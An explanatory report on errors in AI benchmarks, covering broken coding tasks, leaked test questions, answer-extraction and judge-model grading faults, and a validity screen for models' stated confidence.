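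The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI selected because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tasks that reject correct code are bound to be common in such a group. The figure amounts to 82 faulty tasks. If the other 362 tasks in the benchmark were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty, and a model that wrote only correct code would score about 84% unless it happened to pass some of the faulty tests.

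The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. Faulty tests may have caused some of this apparent slowdown in AI progress by limiting how high scores could go.

The selection also made tests that accept bad code very hard to detect. Such a test makes its task easier to pass, so the task is unlikely to be among a model's failures.

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that advice after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks and estimating that about 30% were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspect. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, which identified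 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some of those may be broken too.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the code that the task does not mention | Lowers them |
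| Underspecified prompt | The task leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce and that a programmer could not reasonably infer | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes | Raises them |
| Misleading prompt | The task points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Lowers them |

### How a model can pass 80% of the tasks when 30% are broken

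The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 70%, so some of the broken tasks must be passable. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agent review judged broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken.

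Weak tests explain part of this, since a task with low-coverage tests counts as broken but is easy to pass. The agent review found low coverage in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks. The engineers chose it as the most common problem in 9.4%, or about 69 tasks. If we treat all of these tasks as passable, the ceiling rises to about 77% on the agent review's figures and 75% on the engineers'. That still leaves at least 26 passes unexplained on the agent review's figures and 36 on the engineers'.

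Some of these may be good guesses. If a test requires a particular function name, many correct programs fail, but a correct program that happens to use that name passes, and the surrounding code may make the name easy to guess. A leaked solution would also help, because a model that has memorized the original fix may have memorized the name too. OpenAI found some leaks in SWE-Bench Pro, but they were much rarer than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The reviewers may also have been too harsh and called some usable tasks broken.

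The total score is consistent with each of these explanations, so it leaves the model's real ability uncertain. Suppose that 219 tasks (30%) are broken and 512 are sound. The 587 passes could be all 512 sound tasks and 75 broken ones, or 368 sound tasks and all 219 broken ones, so the model's accuracy on sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. Someone with the item-level data could quickly calculate that accuracy, but OpenAI's audit does not report it.

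### Leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified provides some of the clearest evidence of contamination. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software project being fixed, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. If leaks explain all 31 passes, they added 6.2 points to the model's score. A model that has memorized the original fix can thus pass an overly strict test that a competent programmer would fail.

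OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 could see the solution, another model checked the strongest cases for signs that GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's ID number. These tests show that the models were trained on some of the material, but they do not measure how much this raised their scores.

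The evidence from MMLU is weaker. Gema and colleagues found that some models scored at least as well on faulty law and formal logic questions as on sound ones, and suggested that the models had memorised the answer keys. The law results may have a simpler explanation, because some questions don't say which country's law applies, and a model that assumes American law can choose the expected answer without having seen it before.

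Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the effect by building *MMLU-CF*, a replacement for MMLU. They collected questions from a much wider range of websites, reworded them, shuffled the answer options and kept 10,000 of the questions secret. They also replaced one option with "None of the other choices" in about half of the questions. All 50 models they compared scored 3 to 19 points lower than on MMLU. The top five stayed in the same order, but further down Qwen2-72B fell seven places and Gemma2-27B rose six.

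Most of that drop probably has little to do with leaks. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the new test, 14.6 points lower. Before any rewriting, it scored 79.8% on the new questions, so 8.2 points of the drop come from using different questions, which may be harder. Adding the "None of the other choices" option then lowered its score by another 4.5 points, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this option makes questions harder.

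A better estimate comes from applying the same rewording and shuffling to both MMLU and the new questions. These changes should lower a model's score only if it has memorised the wording instead of understanding the question. GPT-4o lost 3.0 points on MMLU and 1.9 on the new questions, an extra loss of 1.1 points on MMLU. The extra loss was 1.6 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures probably underestimate the full effect of contamination, because a model can still remember a fact from a leaked question after someone rewords it. They are still far smaller than the headline drop.

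Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, tested 12 models on damaged versions of 100 multiple-choice questions to look for memorisation. In the control condition, one copy of a model passed the full question to a second copy, which answered without seeing the original. In the other conditions, between one and nine copies each deleted part of the question, rewrote it and added irrelevant material, and the answering copy saw only these versions. Song and colleagues argued that damaged questions should not produce better answers than intact ones unless the fragments trigger a memory of the original.

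With eight damaged versions of a question, 10 of the 12 models did better than in the control condition, by up to 26 points. However, eight damaged versions may contain more information than one intact version, because they leave out different parts, and several rewordings may help a model that has never seen the question. Comparing one damaged version with one intact version is fairer. In that comparison, only five of the 12 models improved, and across all models 150 answers changed from right to wrong while 112 changed from wrong to right. This is roughly the result expected without memorisation. A control with eight intact versions would have made the larger gains easier to interpret.

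Testers can check for leaks more directly if they keep some questions from the developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of the old version, and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on these problems with its results on the rest. In Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the problems with shared solutions and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems with shared solutions and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison gives no sign that the shared solutions helped the model, but it could easily miss a moderate effect because solutions were withheld for only 53 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 20 in Tier 4.

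### Do stable rankings make the errors harmless?

The cases differ in how many items had faults and in whether anyone rescored the models.

| Benchmark | Items with faults | Scores after repair or replacement | Order of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 42% | Up, with large differences between models | Broadly similar |
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 25% with a changed question or key | Up 8 to 12 points | Unchanged among seven models |
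| MMLU, virology only | 57% | Up about 26 to 36 points | Changed, but by very few questions |
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 16%, if the audit is right | Not rescored in the audit | Unknown |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 27% to 34% | Not rescored in the audit | Unknown |
| MMLU, replaced by MMLU-CF | Different questions | Down 3 to 19 points | Top five unchanged, others moved up to seven places |

Wrong answer keys, misstated questions and overly strict tests lower scores, and on the hardest benchmarks they have lowered them a lot. Weak tests and leaks raise scores. Leaks are the fault most likely to change how models rank, because developers train on different data. But the reordering in MMLU-CF is poor evidence of this, because its MMLU scores came from different sources, including a corrected version of the test for several Qwen models.

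A defender of benchmarks could reply that most people use them to choose between models, and that fixing faulty questions has usually left the ranking unchanged. The two direct comparisons, on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, support this. Repairing about a quarter of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam did not change the order of seven models, and faults were even more common on FrontierMath. A company that only wants the most capable model can probably rely on the old ranking if the leader is well ahead.

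The defence is weaker if the company also cares about price. The repair cut Qwen3-Max's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 by almost two thirds, so a buyer who had paid extra for a 5-point advantage would have got less than 2 points. We also have no comparable rankings from before and after repairs for the two coding benchmarks, where leaks and strict tests can favour the same models.

A stable ranking doesn't help with decisions that depend on an absolute score. OpenAI says that it uses evaluation results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards once a model could solve half of the problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, the reported figures would have put GPT-5.5 well below this threshold on the old version and well above it on the new one, even though its abilities, and possibly its rank, were the same.

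Which errors are more dangerous depends on what the score threshold is for. If a high score triggers safeguards, wrong answer keys and overly strict tests are more dangerous because they can hide a capability. If a model needs a high score to be released, for example on a test of whether it gives safe medical advice, weak tests and leaked questions are more dangerous because they can make an unreliable model look ready.

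A developer can still use a faulty benchmark for some thresholds if it calculates the range of abilities consistent with the score. On SWE-Bench Pro, a score of 80.3% with 30% of the tasks broken implies an accuracy of at least 72% on the sound tasks. This would show that a model had crossed a 70% threshold, but not that it was still below 90%.

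## What happens when test software misrecords what a model answered?

Test software can misrecord a model's answer even when the question is well written and the answer key is correct. It may fail to find the answer in the reply, grade it wrongly, or fill in a missing answer with a value the model never gave. Such errors have changed which of five models came first on a mathematics test. They also produced a dramatic finding about one model's confidence, which its author later withdrew.

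These errors are hard to notice because a data file may show the same 0 for a wrong answer, a correct answer that the grader rejected, and a reply that the software could not read.

### Answers that the software cannot find

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, edited questions from five safety benchmarks to check whether scores changed only when the meaning did. One of their two models was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and one of the benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, Qwen replied in its own words, and the software used a text pattern to search each reply for the chosen option. It found an option for only 44% of the questions and counted the other 56% as wrong.

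The model therefore could not score above 44%, whatever it knew. Li and colleagues later stopped searching the replies and instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, which yields an answer to every question. The model then scored 48.5%. The new software also used a different version of TruthfulQA, so the two methods are not strictly comparable, but 48.5% is higher than the old method could have recorded for this model.

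Replies that the software can't read can also distort a comparison between two versions of a question. If a new layout leads the model to phrase its reply differently, the software may fail to recognise the answer, and the score falls even though the answer is the same. Li and colleagues say this happened in their audit, but according to an appendix, the software dropped any pair with an unreadable reply, which should have limited the distortion.

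The same pattern can work well for one model but badly for another. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports failure rates for many open models. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the pattern failed on 1.1% of replies from Falcon-3-7B and 83% of those from EuroLLM-1.7B. It can also fail more often on a larger model. For Apertus, a Swiss model, it failed on 4.9% of replies from the 8-billion-parameter version and 21.2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter version. If failures count as wrong answers, the larger model can score at most 79% and the smaller one 95%.

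*EuroLLM-22B* argues that testers should measure the ability to follow a requested format separately, and that putting an answer in bold or in a box should not affect a score for knowledge. One could object that following a format is a useful skill, so a model that ignores it should lose marks. A business that feeds replies into other software might agree with that objection, but it would still want to know whether a model had failed at science or at formatting.

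Testers can count the replies that their software fails to read, but they are less likely to notice when it extracts the wrong part of a reply. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) collected answers and stated confidence from 33 models on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. The software recorded the first number after the word "Confidence:". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, sometimes wrote a provisional figure there and a different one at the end, so the software recorded the provisional one. This happened on 82 questions, where the recorded figures averaged 82.0 and the final ones 87.4. The error made almost no difference to the results, but testers could not have detected it from the recorded values alone.

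Extracting answers with text patterns can be reliable on simpler tasks. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared the extracted answer with the actual reply for 100 questionnaire responses per model and found that at least 98% of the extracted answers were correct for every model. A refusal counted as correct only if the software had stored it as missing.

### Five faults in one audit

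The text pattern was one of five kinds of fault that Li and colleagues found in their own audit.

| Kind of fault | What happened |
|---|---|
| Edits that do not reach the scorer | The code stored new labels for the answer options in a field that the scoring program did not read, so it scored the original question twice |
| Unreadable replies | The pattern found an answer to 44% of the questions |
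| Scoring that breaks the benchmark's rules | CrowS-Pairs contrasts more and less stereotyped sentences. The software treated the more stereotyped one as correct, so a strongly biased model scored 99% and looked fair |
| Wrong error bars | The software resampled the original and edited questions separately, although they came in pairs |
| A measure that does not suit the benchmark | The measure rewarded models for changing their answers, but on BBQ, a test of social bias, a fair model should often keep the same answer |

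Li and colleagues introduced one scoring fault while repairing another. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic text, their new code looked for the two possible answers among the 50 words the model was most likely to write next. Usually it found neither. The code then treated both answers as impossible and recorded whichever was more common in the test. The researchers discovered this only when they looked at the probabilities stored for individual items.

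After the repairs, the verdict changed for seven of the ten model-benchmark pairs. The study shows that these faults occur and can change conclusions, but it can't show how common they are elsewhere, because it covers only two small models and 200 items from each of five benchmarks, all run through one team's software.

### Two judges and two different winners

Using a language model as judge instead of a text pattern solves many extraction problems, but the judge can also make mistakes. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, tested this on Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician first reviewed every problem, edited 647 and set aside 247 that an automatic judge could not grade fairly, for example because they asked for a proof or referred to a missing picture. The corrected collection is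 called Omni-MATH-2.

Five models answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and two judge models graded the same answers. One was Omni-Judge, a small model that the makers of the original benchmark had trained to grade answers. The other was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge (%) | Score from GPT-5 mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0 | 86.9 |
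| GPT-5 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9 | 79.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro came third with Omni-Judge and first with the other judge. Its score differed by 6.5 points between the two, while Kimi's hardly changed. A buyer who saw only the Omni-Judge scores would have concluded that Kimi was clearly the best of the five models at mathematics.

To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In some cases the problem or its key was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of the remaining 84 disagreements (96.4%). Its most common error was treating equal expressions as different. In one geometry problem, it marked the model's answer of (3 + √93)/6 wrong, although the key, 1/2 + √93/6, is the same number.

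The 96.4% figure is Omni-Judge's error rate only on answers where the two judges disagreed. Omni-Judge may have graded more than 90% of GPT-5's answers correctly, because the judges disagreed on only 8% of them. Since the check covered only disagreements, it could not find answers that both judges had graded wrongly.

The mistakes also went in both directions. GPT-5's two scores differ by about 1.1 points, or about 44 problems. Since the two judges disagreed on 338 of its answers, GPT-5 mini must have accepted about 191 that Omni-Judge rejected, and rejected about 147 that Omni-Judge accepted. Most of the disagreements therefore cancelled out in GPT-5's total, but not in Gemini's, which differs by about 270 problems between the two judges.

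The gap between the judges was largest on hard problems. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of problems and 12.0 points lower on the hardest quarter. But it scored Kimi 3.9 points higher there. Answers to hard problems are often long expressions with many equivalent forms, so recognising a correct one may take some mathematical skill. If so, a weak judge can stop scores from rising even as models improve.

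The mathematicians checked only GPT-5's answers, so we don't know for certain that Omni-Judge also caused Gemini's low score. It seems likely, since Omni-Judge's main weakness was comparing expressions, whichever model wrote them. Grading by GPT-5 mini raised Gemini's score much more than GPT-5's, so it doesn't seem to have favoured GPT-5, which comes from the same company.

A better judge does not help when the answer key is wrong. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key listed four pairs, but there are infinitely many, such as 9 and 2, which give 85/17 = 5. GPT-5 described the full set. GPT-5 mini, as judge, marked this wrong because it was following instructions from Humanity's Last Exam to trust the key. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, but for bad reasons. Nine of the 12 wrong verdicts that the mathematicians attributed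 to GPT-5 mini came from faulty problems or keys.

Among the problems that Ballon and colleagues had set aside, GPT-5 correctly answered 28 times that it could not solve a problem without the missing picture. Of the two judges, GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

### How 71 declined questions became 71 confident errors

A similar treatment of non-answers led to a false finding about DeepSeek-R1's self-reports. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 questions in six groups. After each answer, the software prompted the model to choose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet that it was correct. A model that can recognise its own mistakes should keep most of its correct answers and withdraw most of its wrong ones.

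Five of the groups, with 452 questions in all, ask the model to choose between two options, such as whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. The sixth has 72 questions with free-text answers, such as the chemical formula for water. Here the model first chose whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. Declining earned a quarter of a mark, so it was a legitimate choice.

DeepSeek-R1 declined 71 of the 72 free-text questions. It had no answers to keep or bet on for those questions, but the harness defaulted to "keep" and "bet". The grader then scored the missing answers as errors, so each declined question appeared in the data as a wrong answer given with full confidence.

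The next step was to compare the model's decisions with its grades. The counts below follow from the figures in Cacioli's original and corrected papers. The original analysis used all 524 questions, while the corrected one left out the free-text group.

| | Correct | Scored as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original analysis, kept | 24 | 71 |
| Original analysis, withdrawn | 423 | 6 |
| Corrected analysis, kept | 24 | 0 |
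| Corrected analysis, withdrawn | 422 | 6 |

The 71 wrong answers that the model supposedly kept are the 71 declined questions. To summarise such a table, Cacioli used the correlation r between keeping an answer and being correct. It is +1 if the model keeps exactly its correct answers and −1 if it keeps exactly its wrong ones. If a and b are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the model kept, and c and d are the numbers that it withdrew, then:

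r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The original counts give a correlation (phi) between the model's confidence and its correctness of (24 × 6 − 71 × 423) / √(95 × 429 × 447 × 77) = −0.80. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, April 2026) called this "a massive inversion", meaning that the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

The companion paper *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) reported, as a practical warning, that R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% on all the questions to 11.3% on the tenth in which it was most confident. R1's highest confidence level, "keep" together with "bet", contained 77 records, of which 71 were declined questions and six were real answers, all correct. A tenth of the test is about 53 records, and six correct answers out of 53 is 11.3%.

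Cacioli withdrew both claims in November 2026. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that r is +0.027 on the other five groups of questions, and accuracy stays near 98% no matter how few of the most confident answers one selects.

The correction does not show that R1's confidence is useful. The model made only six errors on the five groups, too few to tell whether its decisions to withdraw tracked its mistakes. It also withdrew 95% of its correct answers, so someone who used only the answers it kept would lose nearly all the correct ones. Even after the correction, R1 bet more often on its errors (five of six) than on its correct answers (39%). But nothing the model did supported the claim that its most confident answers were mostly errors.

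### What the published numbers already showed

A careful reader could have found the problem in April, because Cacioli's paper on the battery reported that R1 had declined 98.6% of the free-text questions, or 71 of 72. R1's score on those questions, 0.253, matches the average of 71 quarter marks and one half mark. A model that attempted every question and got almost all of them wrong would have scored close to zero.

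The original paper also printed a table of R1's decisions. It showed 77 answers that R1 kept and bet on, 171 that R1 withdrew but bet on, and none in the two categories for answers R1 did not bet on. These add up to 248, but there were 524 questions. The corrected table for the five groups has 275 answers that R1 did not bet on.

The statistical checks in the companion paper did not reveal the mistake. Cacioli split the questions into random halves 1,000 times, each time using one half to classify the models and the other to test the classification. In every split, the models classed as invalid, usually including R1, did worse than those classed as valid. But each half contained about 35 of the declined questions, so both halves contained the same kind of false record. Repeating an analysis on parts of the data can show whether a result depends on a few unusual items, but not whether the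 software recorded the answers correctly.

The free-text group also had a grading fault. The grader compared each answer with the key character by character, so it rejected (1 + √5)/2 when the key was "golden ratio". Across the 20 models, 83 of the 168 answers it scored as errors were correct. A separate, stricter regrading found 73. The models had kept 80 of the 83, so 80 correct answers looked like overconfidence in the data. The grader also accepted some wrong answers, such as 2.7141 when the key was 2.7183.

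Cacioli found these errors by having Anthropic's Claude review the work twice. The review could not rule out similar default values in the five groups that remain in the analysis, because the published data for those groups include the answer key but not the text of the models' replies.

### Confidence figures that the model never gave

Default values also produced a false finding in the Metacognitive Profile Atlas. The prompt asked each model for a confidence between 0 and 100, and the software stored 50 if it could not find a number. For GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 980 of the 1,500 confidence values were this default. The model itself never gave 50, so Cacioli could later identify every default.

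The first version of the atlas had described the model as unusual because its confidence varied more than any other model's, with a standard deviation of 21.3, and was almost unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Cacioli measured this relation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model's AUROC was 0.530, where 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness.

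Both results are roughly what the defaults alone would produce. If the model had given a confidence of 95 every time the software found a number, the mixture of 95s and 50s would have a standard deviation of about 21.

The AUROC takes a little more work. About 65% of the values were defaults, so if we pick one correct and one wrong answer, both have a confidence of 50 in about 43% of cases, and the tie counts as half. In another 45%, one value is a default and the other is genuine. If nearly all genuine values are above 50, the genuine one is higher. It belongs to the correct answer about half the time, because the model's accuracy was about 90% with or without a stated confidence. Only the remaining 12% of pairs compare two genuine values. On the genuine values alone, the AUROC is 0.80. Together:

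0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.80 ≈ 0.54

This is very close to the 0.530 in the first version. In that version, GPT-oss-20B, a model one sixth the size, did much better, and Cacioli concluded that how a model is trained matters more than its size. With the defaults removed, the smaller model's AUROC is 0.793 and the larger one's is 0.800, so Cacioli withdrew that conclusion too.

Different defaults create different false impressions. A default of 50 made GPT-oss-120B look unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The defaults of "keep" and "bet" made R1 look confidently wrong, much as the default of 100 in Humanity's Last Exam makes a model that gives no confidence score look certain. The random letter in *ABCD* distorts accuracy comparisons less, because graders usually mark it wrong, as they would a missing answer.

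Removing the defaults does not fully repair the data, because the missing values may not be a random sample. GPT-oss-120B left out its confidence on 59% of the natural science questions and 74% of the factual recall questions. After Cacioli also removed two unreadable answers, 518 responses remained. The AUROC of 0.80 describes only those responses, and the model's confidence might have been more or less informative on the others. For formal reasoning, the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.92, so we can learn almost nothing from the remaining data about how well the model's confidence works there.

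## How can one tell whether a model's stated confidence carries information?

A model's stated confidence carries information if it tends to be higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. Testers can check this by comparing how often the model is confident in each case. Cacioli did this for 20 models that could keep or withdraw each answer, and found a measurable difference in 15, though for some of these it was too small to be of much use.

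Calibration error does not test whether a model's stated confidence carries information, because a model can have zero error while stating the same confidence every time, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also notes.

### How psychologists check for distorted answers

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (now the MMPI-3) is a questionnaire of several hundred true-or-false statements that psychologists use to assess mental health. Someone who answers "true" to everything without reading the statements still gets a score for anxiety. The test therefore includes validity scales, which measure how a person went about answering. Ohio University's *MMPI-3 Interpretive Worksheet* tells clinicians to begin their reports with threats to validity and adds, "If invalid, do not interpret the rest."

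A brochure from Pearson, which sells the test, lists three groups of validity scales. One detects answers that do not depend on the content of the statements. The other two detect overreporting, in which people exaggerate their problems, and underreporting, in which they play them down.

The scales in the first group use pairs of statements. University of Minnesota Press' *MMPI-2 Training Slides* (2015), which cover an earlier version of the test, describe 47 pairs with similar or opposite content that are used to detect random answers. Another 20 pairs, all opposite in content, are used to detect people who agree or disagree with everything. If the score for random answering is above 80 (the average is 50), the clinician can't interpret the profile.

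Clinicians look at these pairs first because careless answers can resemble exaggeration or denial. Burchett, Dragon and colleagues warn in *'False Feigners'* that this confusion could bias a clinician's view of what the person intended. Researchers use the same order. *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance* excluded every patient with an invalid score on the pairs before applying cut-offs for overreporting and underreporting.

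Cacioli borrowed the principle of checking before interpreting and the names of three scales from a clinical test. The names can mislead because the new indices measure different things. The table compares the new indices with the original scales, which *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace* describes for an earlier version of the test.

| Name | What the clinical scale detects | What the index measures in a model |
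|---|---|---|
| L | Denying common shortcomings | How often the model stays confident when it is wrong |
| Fp | Answers that are unusual even among psychiatric patients | How often the model lacks confidence when it is right |
| RBS | Exaggerated memory complaints | Whether low confidence is more common on right answers than on wrong ones |

The clinical cut-offs are based on comparisons with large groups of people. Nobody has such norms for language models, so Cacioli chose thresholds based on when confidence would become useless for telling good answers from bad.

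### Four counts and three rates

The screen first removes non-answers and any confidence value that the software filled in, then sorts the remaining answers into four groups. For example, a made-up model answered 500 questions, 460 correctly and 40 incorrectly.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kept (high confidence) | a = 437 | b = 36 |
| Withdrawn (low confidence) | c = 23 | d = 4 |

L is the share of errors that the model kept:

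L = b/(b + d) = 36/40 = 0.90

Fp is the share of correct answers that it withdrew:

Fp = c/(a + c) = 23/460 = 0.05

RBS is the withdrawal rate on correct answers minus the withdrawal rate on errors. It should be negative, because a model ought to withdraw its errors more often:

RBS = Fp − (1 − L) = 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05

The correlation r between keeping an answer and being correct, calculated in the same way as for DeepSeek-R1, is 0.06.

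The screen calculates each rate only if there are at least ten answers. It also calculates a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true values that would fit the data. Cacioli uses standard formulas for these intervals, Wilson's for L and Fp and Newcombe's for RBS. The screen classifies a model as Invalid if it clearly shows any of three patterns.

| Pattern | Threshold | Invalid if the interval lies above |
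|---|---|---|
| The model withdraws most of its correct answers | Fp of 0.50 or more | 0.40 |
| The model keeps nearly all its errors | L of 0.95 or more | 0.90 |
| Confidence points the wrong way | RBS above 0 | 0 |

If a model crosses a threshold but its interval extends too low, the verdict is Indeterminate. A model that crosses no threshold is Valid only if its whole interval for RBS is below zero. If that interval includes zero, the verdict is also Indeterminate. If there are too few errors to calculate RBS, the model is Uncertifiable.

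Cacioli added the condition for Valid after simulating models with known behavior. One of them kept 80% of its answers at random, so its choices of which answers to keep carried no information, but the older rules still passed it about half the time. The added condition reduced this to 2% or 3%.

The made-up model crosses no threshold, but its interval for RBS runs from about −0.18 to +0.01, so the verdict is Indeterminate. Using only the answers the model kept raises accuracy from 92.0% to 92.4% (437/473). The user通 discards 23 correct answers along with four errors.

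With ten times as many questions and the same rates, the interval would shrink to about −0.08 to −0.02, and the model would count as Valid. Its confidence would be no more useful than before, and accuracy would still rise by only 0.4 points. A Valid verdict means that confidence tracks correctness to some, possibly very small, degree.

### What wrong answer keys do to the table

The screen relies on the grades, so a wrong answer key can make a model look overconfident even when it identifies its errors correctly. Suppose a model answers 500 questions, makes 20 errors and withdraws exactly those 20, giving L = 0 and r = 1. If the answer key is wrong for 20 of the questions it got right, the grader records 40 errors, including 20 answers the model kept. L rises to 0.50, so the model appears to stay confident on half its errors, and r falls to 0.69.

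This distortion gets worse as models improve, because correct answers marked wrong make up a larger share of their recorded errors. Suppose a model makes only two real errors and withdraws both, but keeps 38 correct answers that are marked wrong. Its L is 38/40 = 0.95, so the screen would classify it as Indeterminate for keeping nearly all its errors, even though it withdrew both real ones. This would require wrong keys on 7.6% of the questions.

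Wrong answer keys also distort measured calibration. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. If one key in ten is wrong and the model never matches a wrong key, the grader marks only 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of those answers correct, so the model looks 9 points overconfident.

Zhai and colleagues measured a much larger effect when they repaired Humanity's Last Exam. On the items whose question or answer key they had changed, calibration error fell from 63% to 28% for GPT-5.2 and from 70% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Across seven models, it fell by 29 to 42 points. Accuracy on the same items rose by about as much, so most of the improvement probably came from fairer grading rather than from changes in the models' stated confidence.

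Zhai and colleagues compared each model's confidence on the original and repaired versions of faulty questions. Average confidence was between 1.83 and 11.08 points higher on the repaired versions, depending on the model, but it hardly changed over the whole test. Models therefore seem to express slightly less confidence when a question is ambiguous or contradictory, and Zhai and colleagues suggest using low confidence to find such questions. However, an average shift of a few points doesn't show that this would work for single items. Nor would low confidence identify sound questions with wrong answer keys, because the model never sees the key.

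### Twenty models, 15 of them Valid

Cacioli applied the corrected screen to the 452 two-option questions in the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery. It classified one of the 20 models as Invalid, four as Indeterminate and 15 as Valid. The five models not classified as Valid fell short for different reasons.

| Model | Errors | L | Fp | r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | Too few errors | 0.95 | 0.03 | Invalid |
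| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 | Indeterminate |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 87 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.08 | Indeterminate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.31 | Valid |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.29 | Valid |

DeepSeek-R1 is classified as Invalid because it withdrew nearly all of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all of its answers, including 23 of the 24 wrong ones. GPT-5.4 nano withdrew many answers but was only slightly more likely to withdraw wrong answers than correct ones.

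The two Valid models have almost the same correlation, but their confidence is useful in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew only three answers, all of them wrong. Discarding them loses no correct answers but raises accuracy only from 93.4% to 94.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 withdrew 28 of its 47 errors, along with 78 correct answers, about a fifth of its correct total. Discarding these raises accuracy from 89.6% to 94.5%. Losing that many correct answers might be acceptable in a hospital if a doctor could handle the withdrawn questions, but probably not in a search engine.

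Gemini 3.1 Pro was not rated Invalid because it made too few errors. If a model keeps all n of its errors, the lower end of Wilson's interval for L is n/(n + 3.84), which first exceeds the 0.90 threshold when n is 35. If L is exactly 0.95, passing that threshold takes 139 errors. A model that is right 92% of the time would have to answer about 440 questions to make 35 errors, and about 1,740 to make 139. Half of the 20 models made fewer than 35 errors.

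Many of the verdicts are also unstable. Cacioli drew 1,000 random halves of the questions and rescreened each model on each half. Only six of the 20 models received their original verdict at least 90% of the time, and Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model rated Valid, received it only 27% of the time. Halving the questions also halves the number of errors, so verdicts from the full set should be more stable than this, but a few hundred questions are still too few to give a stable verdict for any model near a threshold.

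### Confidence on a scale from 0 to 100

If a model gives a confidence number instead of choosing to keep or withdraw its answer, the tester has to decide which numbers count as high confidence. This cutoff can determine the verdict because models use such a small part of the scale. Cacioli screened the 33 models in the Metacognitive Profile Atlas, and the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of its answers.

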